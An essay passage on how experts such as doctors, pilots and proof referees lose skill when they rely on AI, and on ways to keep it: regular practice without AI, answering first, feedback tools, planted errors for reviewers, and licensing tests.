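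*When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) points out that losing a skill looks harmless if AI is always available and reliable, but this argument fails where the tool is weakest. Calculators meet the condition, but an AI system that still needs expert review does not, because the review exists to catch its mistakes. AI could meet the condition in fields where experts' overrides already do more harm than good, unless the system starts to fail in a new way that nobody is left to recognise.

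### Ways to keep the skill

The most common proposal for preserving skill is regular work without AI. Bainbridge suggested that operators control the plant by hand for a short period in each shift, or practise on simulators if that is impractical. Van de Sande and colleagues and the World Economic Forum article recommend something similar for doctors and office workers. Doctors in the colonoscopy studies worked both with and without AI, though not as part of a practice programme. The Polish doctors' results fell even though they did nearly half of their examinations without AI after it arrived, while the Japanese doctors' results did not decline. A proper test would randomly assign experts to a practice programme.

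According to the World Economic Forum article, which takes pilots as its model, pilots must regularly fly without autopilot. Eleven of the 16 pilots in Casner's study sometimes did so, but none practised navigating without the flight computer, the task on which they made their most serious mistakes. Practice therefore has to cover reasoning as well as routine tasks. Doctors who practise without AI on real patients may also deny those patients its benefits. Simulated cases avoid this problem, but as Bainbridge noted, no simulator can reproduce a fault that nobody has foreseen.

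Answering before seeing the AI's answer would give experts practice on every case. The dermatologists in Küper's study worked this way, but the study measured how they responded to advice and did not track their skill over time. The method also takes longer. Bainbridge cites a 1980 experiment in which a computer aid made performance worse because operators still made the decisions themselves and then also had to check the computer. A referee cannot write a 100-page proof before reading one, but could first write down how they expect the proof to go and where they expect it to be hard.

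Software can also discourage people from relying on AI. *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026) reports that people delegated less of their thinking to an AI assistant when they received feedback about their own thinking. Relying less on AI could plausibly help people keep a skill, but lower reliance doesn't prove that they keep it.

Planting errors in an AI system's output would give reviewers practice at checking it. Bainbridge warned that operators would stop trusting a system if designers artificially made it fail more often. Telling reviewers right after each case which errors were planted might limit that problem, and would give them quick feedback.

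Licensing tests are harder to judge, because none of these studies tried one on people who review AI. The World Economic Forum article proposes that overseers demonstrate that they can override a system. Aviation's rules on recent experience are a partial precedent. According to Casner and colleagues, pilots may go almost two years without flying and still fly alone by sight, but only six months if they fly by instruments, which takes more reasoning. These rules count flights rather than test ability. Casner's pilots had flown an average of more than 600 hours in the previous year, but 15 of the 16 made significant errors when they had to navigate without the computer.

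A better test would include AI answers with planted errors, because a reviewer who can solve every case alone may still approve a persuasive mistake. The test would also remove some people from fields that already have too few referees, so institutions would have to pay for retraining as well as testing. Bainbridge expected the most successful automated systems, which rarely need a person to step in, to need the most investment in training.
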